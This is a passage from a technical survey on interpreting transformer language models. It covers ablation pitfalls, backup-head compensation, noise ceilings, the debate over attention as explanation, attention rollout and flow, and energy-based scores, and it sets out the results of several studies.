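where $m$ is the midpoint between the component's values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original. The original value has a dose of +1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value -1. In the example above, replacing 11 with zero gives a dose of -10, which puts the component ten times as far from the midpoint as the partner's value is. Replacing 9 with zero gives +10, so the supposed removal makes the original signal ten times as strong. A researcher who zeroes the component on both inputs and averages the results combines two opposite interventions.

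### When other components make up for the loss

The rest of a network can also hide the effect of a removal. In the task with Mary and John, three heads of GPT-2 small, called name movers, write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the correct name's 2.57-logit lead over the other name by only 0.28 logits. Eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A model may therefore be using a component even when ablating it has little effect.

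The backups are also hard to find. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score that uses only these quantities can distinguish them. Their method measures the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

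Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the same task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result into parts:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The measured harm $H$ is the fall in the correct name's lead, and $D$ is what the zeroed heads had directly contributed to that lead. $R$ is the gain from certain other heads, which normally suppress the name and now do so less. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all remaining components, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. When the direct contribution was 0.5 logits, removing it reduced the lead by 0.38 logits in the largest model but raised it by 0.05 logits in the smallest. Judged by ablation, the heads in the smallest model would therefore appear slightly harmful, even though they directly supported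 the right answer.

One reason for the difference is that the suppressing heads took away 1.1 logits in an ordinary run of the smallest model and only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to release. The largest model still compensated, however. Gupta and colleagues ran the models again with the suppressing heads and the main backup heads fixed at their original outputs, so that they could not react. Removing a contribution of 0.85 logits from the largest model then did 1.02 logits of harm instead of 0.58. In the smallest model, removing a contribution of 0.80 logits did 0.73 logits of harm instead of -0.07, which was a slight improvement. These results cover only one kind of sentence, and compensation may follow a different pattern on other tasks.

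It is tempting to describe backups as switching on when they detect damage, but Ahmad and colleagues found a simpler mechanism. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contribution of 81 later units, which mostly followed a straight line:

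$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept is what a unit contributes when the main signal is absent, and the slope $\gamma$ is how much that contribution changes with the signal. Of the 68 units with a clear slope, 52 had a negative one. These units counteract the signal in the intact model and stop doing so when the signal is removed. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads in the circuit for the name task. Seven followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

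This account is consistent with the existence of dormant backups. A unit with an intercept of 1 and a slope of -1 contributes nothing at the original dose of 1, because its support and its opposition cancel. At a dose of 0 it contributes 1, so it appears to have switched on, although its behaviour follows the same line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues chose their units for having readable links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for whole networks.

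Whether compensation counts as an error in the yardstick depends on the aim. If the aim is to predict what happens when a part is missing, it isn't an error, because the compensation would happen then too, and a proxy that doesn't account for it will be wrong. If the aim is to find out what the model relied on in the original run, the ablation effect can be too small, and the proxy may be closer to the truth. The same ambiguity arises with tokens. If a date appears twice in a document, removing either mention may change nothing, even if the model used both.

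The reverse experiment can help with such cases. The researcher runs the altered prompt and restores one value from the original run, which Kramár and colleagues call denoising. If either mention of the date is enough for the answer, restoring either one will bring the answer back, so both will appear important. Denoising can still miss a component whose effects along different routes cancel. Kramár and colleagues highlight one whose direct effect on the output was 12.2 times its total effect.

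### Head ablations that removed the wrong thing

The code for an ablation may also contain a mistake. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in an existing program for zeroing heads. An attention layer joins its heads' outputs into one long vector, then multiplies it by a matrix that mixes them. To remove a head, the program should zero that head's section of the vector before the multiplication. Instead, it zeroed a section of the same length afterwards, when each entry could contain something from every head.

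Suppose two heads produce 1 and 3, and the layer outputs their sum and their difference, 4 and -2. Removing the head that produces 1 should change the outputs to 3 and -3. Zeroing the first output gives 0 and -2, which is not the result of removing either head.

Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. A head's ablation effect was the drop in that word's log-probability. The effects from the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and the five most important heads in one version were all different from the five in the other. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

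A mistake like this is easy to miss because the program still runs and the model's output still changes. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) describes a check that can catch mistakes in how a program identifies heads. It recomputes the heads' outputs from the recorded attention weights and value vectors, then compares them with the vector that enters the output matrix. In a small Pythia model, the relative error was 0.0002 with the correct arrangement and between 1.39 and 1.50 when the heads were in the wrong order or the code left out a step that rearranges the data.

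Huang also shows that accuracy can be a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying examples correctly, and removing a head could make the correct answer much less probable without changing the model's top prediction. On simple additions its accuracy was 0.0%, so no ablation could lower it. The log-probability of the correct answer could still change in both cases.

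Some of the heads with the largest measured effects may rank highly by luck, so Huang selected five heads using 100 examples and measured their effects on another 100. Removing one of them reduced the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. Four of the five were in the first two layers, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers as the selected five, and removing one of these reduced it by 0.051 on average. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the selected five.

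These controls show that the heads mattered for copying, but don't establish that they mattered only for copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, and about 8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference fell to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The evidence for a specific effect was much stronger in DistilGPT2, where none of the 1,000 random sets matched the selected heads.

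Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured effect may be spoofing. The experiments also cover only two small models from the same family. But the hook error would affect any model that mixes its heads' outputs in this way.

### Noise in the measured effects

Even a correct ablation gives somewhat different results with different replacement words or test examples. If the measured effects are partly noise, even a score equal to the true effects won't match the measurements perfectly. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation such a score could reach with the measured effects. The concept is common in neuroscience, where researchers test how well models predict noisy brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to estimate it.

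Suppose each measurement is the true effect plus independent noise. If the true effects have variance $S$ across tokens and the noise has variance $N$, two sets of measurements will have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{S}{S + N}$$

Averaging the two halves the noise variance. True effects then account for $S/(S + N/2)$ of the variance of the average, which equals $2r/(1+r)$. The ceiling is the square root of this share:

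$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

For example, if two measurements agree at $r = 0.6$, the share is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$ and the ceiling is about 0.87. A score that correlates with the average at 0.65 has reached 75% of that ceiling. Treating 0.6 itself as the ceiling, a confusion that Maier and colleagues also mention, would make the score appear to exceed the maximum. With only one measurement per token, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77.

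The formula is exact only when its assumptions hold. It applies to ordinary correlations, so it is only a rough guide for rank correlations. Jin and colleagues, whose two replacements gave a ceiling of 0.86 to 0.91, call it a heuristic for this reason. Maier and colleagues show that common estimators can underestimate the ceiling, for instance when the true signal differs between repetitions.

The formula also doesn't detect errors that repeat, so repeatable measurements can have a high ceiling and still measure the wrong thing. Zeroing the same head twice on the same text gives identical results, so $r$ is 1, but both measurements include the same damage from the zero. Huang's faulty program would presumably also have given consistent results.

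The ceiling helps determine whether a weak correlation is due to the score or to noisy measurements. Basavaraj and Kumar tested a proxy based on the angle between a head's output and the current token's value vector. They removed the part of the output that pointed along this vector and measured the change in loss on two sets of 64 documents. Across the heads of Pythia-160M, the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.42, which gives a ceiling of 0.77 for their average. The proxy's correlation was 0.15, about a fifth of the ceiling, so noise explains little of its failure. In Pythia-2.8B, the two sets of effects correlated at 0.63, and the proxy's correlation with the measured effects was 0.003.

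### Correlations within prompts and over pooled data

A researcher with data from many prompts can compute one correlation for each prompt and average them, or combine all the tokens and compute a single correlation. The results can differ completely, even in sign. Consider three tokens from each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Scores | Ablation effects |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 |
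| Long | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |

Within each prompt, the score ranks the tokens in the reverse order of their effects, so the Spearman correlation is -1. Over all six tokens, the correlation is +0.54 because tokens in the short prompt have both higher scores and larger effects.

Average attention weights depend on text length. Because the weights sum to one, the average is 0.1 when a query can attend to ten tokens and 0.001 when it can attend to a thousand. If removing a single word also has a larger effect in short texts, pooling words from texts of different lengths will produce a positive correlation between attention and ablation effect, even if attention doesn't predict which word in a text matters most. Jin and colleagues avoided this by computing the correlation within each prompt before averaging.

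Layers can have the same effect as prompts. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) examined 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B. Heads with a high score for copying text were unusually common among those whose removal did the most harm. Within one of these layers, though, removing heads with higher scores tended to do less harm, a correlation of 0.37 in the opposite direction from the one expected. The two results come from different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that attention agreed with interventions across layers but not across heads.

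A correlation within a group can also be low because the true effects vary little while the noise is as large as in other groups. For the less relevant words in the synthetic prompts of Jin and colleagues, the effects measured with two different replacements correlated at only 0.29 to 0.43, which lowers the ceiling to between 0.67 and 0.78. Researchers who report a correlation for such a group therefore need a ceiling computed from that group.

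The correlation that matters depends on how the score is used. Finding which words of a document an answer depended on requires a score that predicts the effects of ablation within a single prompt, but a high correlation across layers is enough if the goal is only to choose which layers to examine.

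## The first experiments on attention as explanation, 2019 to 2023

In 2019, researchers began comparing attention weights with the effects of removing words. They first tested text classifiers with a recurrent encoder, not transformers. A recurrent encoder is a network that reads a text word by word and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of the hidden states, and an output layer turned this average into a prediction. The usual encoder, the BiLSTM, reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from every word.

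### Correlations in recurrent classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each test text, they left out one word at a time, measured how much the output probabilities changed and compared these changes with the attention weights. They made the same comparison with gradients. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The table shows some of their results, with a range where the results differed between the two or three predicted classes.

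| Task | Leave-one-out, recurrent | Gradient, recurrent | Gradient, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Type of anaemia, from hospital notes | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

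A τ of 0.30 means that attention and the leave-one-out effects ranked 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kendall values tend to be lower than Spearman values, and for normally distributed data, a τ of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.44. Attention therefore predicted ablation effects in these models weakly, but usually better than chance.

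The last column comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information from only one word. With this encoder, attention agreed much better with gradients, and its τ with the leave-one-out effects was about 0.375 higher on average than in the recurrent models. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder was the problem, because it computes attention over hidden states that mix many words, while a heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

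Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise from many irrelevant words could have lowered the correlations. But noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have affected the averaging models and lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out effects. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention might still have picked out the few most important words correctly.

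### Different attention, same prediction

Jain and Wallace's second experiment kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model's attention focused most on the word "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also found weights that focused most on "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01.

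For each text, an optimiser searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as two sets of weights can. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words strongly indicate the disease, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

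Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map of attention cannot show why the model made its prediction, since a very different map would have given the same output. But their experiment changed the attention weights without removing any words. If two hidden states contain the same information, moving attention from one to the other has little effect on the prediction, but deleting the word that supplied the information may change it. So although the prediction often didn't depend on the exact weights, the words with high weights may still have been important.

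### Erasing weights until the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested whether attention at least ranked the hidden states correctly. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the output layer again. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible classes. Some models applied attention to all the words together, while others applied it to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences.

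They first compared the item with the highest attention weight with one chosen at random. Erasing the top item nearly always changed the output probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar weights. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, 8% to 12% of cases were ones where erasing the top sentence changed the decision but erasing the random one did not. In 84% to 90% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer. This may be because several sentences were each enough to identify the right class.

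Serrano and Smith then erased items in order of attention until the model's decision changed. If another order needed fewer erasures, attention had not ranked the most important items first. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often did better. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Attention still usually beat a random order, so they called it a noisy predictor of importance.

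Models in which each word's vector could include information only from nearby words changed their decisions after far fewer erasures than models with recurrent encoders. Models with no encoder needed fewer still, and in those models attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith inferred that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a class over many hidden states. They noted that they hadn't tested self-attention, the kind transformers use, or tasks such as language modelling, where almost any change might alter the top prediction.

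### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights on two grounds. First, Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the part of the model that computes them and had chosen new ones for each text independently, so they had not shown that any model would produce such weights. Second, finding another explanation does not refute the original one. A classifier that reduces a text, averaging 179 tokens, to a single number can reach that number in many ways.

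Their own tests used LSTM models on two-class tasks. They first trained versions that had to give every hidden state equal weight. On the two news datasets, F1 (an accuracy score with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01. On the one that separates hockey from baseball, it fell from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that such datasets cannot settle whether attention explains predictions, so they dropped both. The hockey and baseball dataset also had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Because the test involves retraining, it shows that a model can do without learned attention but doesn't show whether the original model relied on it.

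They also trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without any attempt to change it. It varied little for film-review sentences, but for hospital notes from patients without diabetes it varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

A third test imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simple network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't improve its performance.

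| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights worked better than equal weights and better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they contain some information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show which words a particular LSTM used, because two models can rely on different, equally informative words.

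The last row comes from the fourth test, which addressed the first objection. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions while making their attention as different as possible from the original. Depending on how strongly training rewarded the difference, some models had clearly different attention and F1 scores as good as the original's, such as 0.906 on film reviews. Their attention differed less from the original than the attention found by searching separately for each text, and the simple network usually performed poorly when guided by the most divergent weights.

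This confirmed part of the original claim, because two models with different attention can make nearly the same predictions across a whole dataset. But the adversarial model has different parameters, and each model's attention weights could correctly describe its own computation. Only ablations in each model could settle whether they do. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. They mainly defended attention as a plausible explanation, and did not challenge its weak correlations with leave-one-out effects.

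### Why changing the weights had so little effect

Later in 2019, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* argued that attention over a single text works like a gate, scaling each hidden state up or down without comparing it with anything else, so the weights needn't reflect the reasons for a prediction. The argument doesn't apply when attention also depends on a second text, such as a question, or on the current state of a model that is generating text. The experiments on altered weights partly support this distinction. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that randomly shuffling the weights had a considerable effect on the CNN questions, and *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, for question answering and sentence pairs, adversarial training failed to produce different attention.

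The argument about gates doesn't apply to decoder-only transformers, because they generate text and their attention depends on a query from the current position. Gating doesn't explain the weak correlations either. The correlation for the CNN questions was one of the lowest, at 0.16, even though attention there depended on the question.

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) found a geometric reason why shuffling had so little effect. The hidden states of an LSTM point in similar directions, with an average cosine to their mean of 0.43 to 0.77, depending on the dataset. A weighted average of similar vectors changes little when the weights change. Whether this applies to transformers depends on the model. Mudarisov and colleagues found median cosines between value vectors of about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. If many vectors of equal length have a cosine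 of $c$ with one another, their cosine to the mean is about $\sqrt{c}$, so these medians would correspond to roughly 0.32 and 0.63. This rough comparison puts Gemma within the LSTM range and LLaMA and Mistral below it.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

Transformers made the problem of mixed hidden states harder, because they have many attention layers and each one mixes the positions again. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back through all the layers to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the attention weights over the heads of each layer and adding the residual connection, through which a position keeps its own vector:

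$$A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(W_\ell + I)$$

Here $W_\ell$ is the matrix of averaged weights in layer $\ell$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula counts attention and the residual connection equally and leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices, $A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. This multiplies the weights along each path from an input token to the output position and adds up the products. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from the token to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe must share its capacity.

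Suppose a model has two layers and reads two tokens, A and Z, and the answer comes from Z's position. A attends only to itself. Z attends to A with a weight of 0.2 in the first layer and 0.6 in the second. Accounting for the residual connection halves these weights to 0.1 and 0.3, and Z's weights on itself become 0.9 and 0.7. Information from A can move to Z in either layer, so there are two paths. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products, which gives A a score of $1 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.37$. Flow treats the weights as capacities. The smallest capacities on the two paths are 0.3 and 0.1, so flow gives A a score of 0.4.

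Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer encoder, in which every position could attend to every other. They trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets", and it was right 96% of the time. They then replaced each token in turn with a marker for unknown words, an ablation they called blank-out, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation between each method's scores and these changes over 2,000 sentences. The scores use attention from a special classification token, whose final vector determines the prediction.

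| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | -0.11 | -0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention. But raw attention had already reached 0.69 in the first layer, so tracing attention through six layers gained almost nothing over using the first layer's raw attention. The first-layer results also show how much a single token can matter. There, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only in the residual connection, which halves all the weights and then adds one half to the classification token's weight for itself. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the classification token moving to the top of the ranking.

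The evidence beyond this small model was weak. Abnar and Zuidema also studied DistilBERT, a larger pre-trained encoder that classified the sentiment of sentences, but they compared the scores only with gradients, on 100 examples, and no correlation exceeded 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared rollout and flow only with raw attention and had not tested them on benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model. The first objection is valid, but benchmarks of that kind matter less for predicting ablation effects, which depend on the model.

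Abnar and Zuidema also warned that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder, where later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, and advised correcting for this. Later intervention tests on decoder-only models gave different results. At one end of the range, rollout agreed moderately with the interventions. At the other, Jin and colleagues found in 2026 that both methods mostly track a token's position.

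### Adding the value vectors

*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, which introduced value-weighted attention in 2020, showed why raw attention weights can mislead in BERT. In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the Spearman correlation between attention weights and the lengths of projected value vectors was -0.69 for the special tokens that separate passages, -0.25 for commas and full stops, and -0.06 for ordinary words. Separators thus received a lot of attention but contributed little to the attention output. This finding carried over to decoder-only models, where the first token usually acts as an attention sink, as separators do in BERT.

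The study tested the new score on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, including the value vectors reduced the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. This makes the score a more plausible guide to which words correspond. But the study removed no tokens, and a word's translation isn't necessarily the word whose removal would change the output most.

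In 2023, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared Value Zeroing scores, attention weights and value-weighted attention with the effects of ablation. The researchers used rollout to combine each score across all the layers of BERT. They then ranked the words in sentences that test grammatical agreement, both by each combined score and by the effect of blanking out each word. The tests included a version of BERT fine-tuned on this task.

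| Score | Pre-trained BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | -0.10 | -0.07 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The first row shows attention rollout, tested on a task much like Abnar and Zuidema's. Its correlation with blank-out was 0.71 in their small encoder but slightly negative in BERT, so the original validation did not generalise even to another encoder. BERT's heavy attention to special tokens may be part of the reason, since value-weighted attention, which discounts those tokens, did better.

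Value Zeroing did best, with a correlation of 0.31. This is low partly because one word determines the right answer in this task. As in the earlier 12-word example, a score that ranks the crucial word first and the others at random has a low correlation, averaging 0.27 for ten words. Value Zeroing could therefore have found the crucial word nearly every time, but we can't tell from the correlation alone. It also needs more computation than reading the attention weights, because it is an ablation inside each layer rather than a proxy.

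### A causal language model

Apart from the translation model, which also had a decoder, the transformers in these experiments were encoders. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, studied OPT-125M, a small decoder-only model that predicts the next token. They split its final logits $z$ into a contribution $z'_k$ from each input token and a remainder that belongs to no particular token. Subtracting one contribution gives a new probability for the next token $w$, and the importance of token $k$ is

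$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w \mid z) - \log_2 P(w \mid z - z'_k)$$

The split adds up exactly to the original logits because it uses the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and replaces each nonlinear function in the feed-forward networks with its tangent line at the value it received in that run. Computing it takes only one forward pass. But removing the token from the input would change the weights, factors and tangent lines, so $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ is also a proxy score, and the study does not compare attention with a real ablation.

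Average attention correlated only weakly with $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ in every layer, and gradients correlated somewhat more strongly. Oh and Schuler calculated Pearson correlations over up to 163 million pairs of a context token and a prediction, pooled from many texts, so the results don't show how well attention ranks the tokens within one prompt.

Attention agreed best with $\Delta\mathrm{LP}$ in the first layer, as raw attention had with blank-out in Abnar and Zuidema's encoder. Each key and value in that layer comes from a single token, whereas those in later layers come from vectors that attention has already mixed. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in recurrent encoders. This part of the 2019 criticism does apply to decoder-only transformers, although mixing need not make attention useless. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attention-based methods had attributed the output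 of some language models accurately and that of others very inaccurately.

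## Tests of energy scores

Some researchers work with attention logits instead of attention weights. They often call a logit, or some function of the logits, an energy. A high energy goes with more attention under some definitions and less under others. The word comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into states of low energy. By that analogy, a low energy between two tokens might mark a strong connection, one whose removal would matter.

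| Energy | Formula | What it describes | A high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred logit | $s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_m s_{im}$ | one query and one key | much attention |
| Pair energy | $-s_{ij}$ | one query and one key | little attention |
| Row energy | $-\log \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$ | one query and all its keys | keys match the query poorly |
| Interaction energy | $\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot x_j}$ | all the tokens in one layer | tokens have similar vectors |
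| Merging energy | average similarity to other keys | one token | many tokens resemble it |

When "energy" means the attention logit before the softmax, high energy means high attention. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of this definition that first subtracts the query's average logit.

The pair energy of two tokens is the negative of their attention logit. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, take it from the physics of magnets, where two spins (tiny magnets) have an energy of $-J\, S_i \cdot S_j$ that depends on how well they line up. Token vectors replace the spins, and a head's query and key matrices replace the coupling $J$.

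### Pair energy and attention weight

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log a_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

The last term is the same for every key that a query reads, so sorting one query's keys in one head from lowest to highest pair energy gives the same order as sorting them from most to least attention. For those keys, the two scores have Spearman correlations of the same size with any set of ablation effects, so they predict the order of the effects equally well.

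Pair energy therefore has the same faults as attention weights, which were described earlier. In the head with three tokens, the most attended token had the lowest pair energy, and masking it changed nothing. Attention sinks also have very low pair energies. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, Lee found that the first token's logit was 6.1 above the query's average, while the logit between a position and itself was 1.5 above it.

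The equivalence no longer holds when researchers average over heads. Suppose token A has a logit 2 higher than token B in two heads, and B has a logit 5 higher than A in a third. If the heads read only these two tokens, A gets 88% of the attention in the first two heads and 1% in the third, an average of 59%. But B has the higher average logit and therefore the lower average pair energy. Extreme logits affect average energy more than average attention because an attention weight cannot exceed one.

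Energy scores are also unreliable for comparing pairs from different queries. Adding a constant to all the logits of one query changes the energy of every pair for that query, but it leaves the attention weights and the output the same because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number. Such shifts can occur in trained models if the keys in a head share a component, which adds the same amount to all the logits of a query but a different amount for different queries.

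If two queries attend to the same three value vectors, one with logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the other with logits of 12, 11 and 10, both have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cutting corresponding edges therefore has equal effects. If these effects also follow the order of the attention weights, attention ranks the six edges perfectly. Pair energy ranks all three edges of the second query first, including the one with a weight of only 0.09, so the size of its correlation with the effects falls from 1 within each query to 0.48 across all six edges.

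Subtracting the average logit, as Lee does, removes this problem, but the centred logits still don't account for the length of the context. Suppose the prompt contained a second copy of the whole context and all the logits stayed the same. Every attention weight would halve, and by the masking formula the effect of cutting any one edge would fall to less than half, but the centred logits would not change.

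A derivation in *WISH* shows what the logit leaves out. If $z$ is the output logit computed at a layer, and $g_j$ is its sensitivity to the attention weight of token $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the sensitivities, weighted by attention. Raising a token's attention logit thus helps the answer only if the token supports it more than the tokens that lose attention do. The same product appears in the approximation that *WISH* uses for knockouts. When $z$ depends linearly on the head's output, dividing the product by $1 - a_j$ and reversing its sign gives the exact change that masking the token causes. The pair energy affects this change only through $a_j$. Two keys with equal energies can therefore have effects of opposite sign.

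### The energy of a whole row

Other energies describe a whole network or a whole query instead of a pair. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind them using Hopfield networks, which store memories and retrieve them from partial or corrupted cues. Each state of the network has a single energy, and every update lowers it until the network settles at a local minimum, which is a stored memory.

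In transformers built on this principle, attention has an energy equal to the negative log-sum-exp of a query's logits, the row energy in the table. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, split it into two parts:

$$-\log \sum_m e^{s_m} = -\sum_m a_m s_m - H(a)$$

The first sum is the expected logit, which measures how well the keys that receive attention match the query. $H(a)$ is the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when attention is spread out. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the expected logit is 1.58 and the entropy is 0.83, so the row energy is -2.41.

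A row energy is a single number for all the keys together, so it cannot rank them. Keys could instead be ranked by how much the row energy changes when each one is removed. Removing key $j$ raises the energy by $-\log(1 - a_j)$, which depends only on the key's attention weight. The energy of -2.41, for example, rises to -1.31 without the first key. This ranking again matches the attention order, so removing keys and measuring only the row energy adds no information about the values.

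Dotlačil and Takmaz used energy to predict how long people take to read each word. Their model, NRGPT, applies the same transformer block six times, with each step designed to lower the energy. They compared 24 pairs of sentences such as "the firemen that called the residents" and "the firemen that the residents called". People read the verb more slowly in the second version. The model's energy at the fifth step was also higher there, by 55 units on average, but the difference was no longer significant at the sixth step. Surprisal, a standard measure of how unexpected a word is, did not distinguish the two versions.

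The study's energy score also includes a term for the feed-forward network. Attention entropy alone can't explain the result, because entropy was higher in the harder sentences, and higher entropy lowers the energy. The other terms must have raised the energy by more than entropy lowered it. Energy also improved predictions of reading times on three collections of ordinary texts. These results are evidence about human reading. The study removed no tokens, and a word that takes effort to read isn't necessarily one that the model's output depends on.

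### The spin-model study of GPT-2

Bhattacharjee and Lee came closer to testing an energy score by ablation. They used the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small to test a theory by Huo and Johnson that treats tokens as interacting spins. They wrote 20 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect continuation. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is" had the continuations "Berlin" and "Rome".

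For each head and prompt, they calculated how strongly the head should favour the correct word:

$$\Delta L_{\text{head}} = o \cdot (u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{incorrect}})$$

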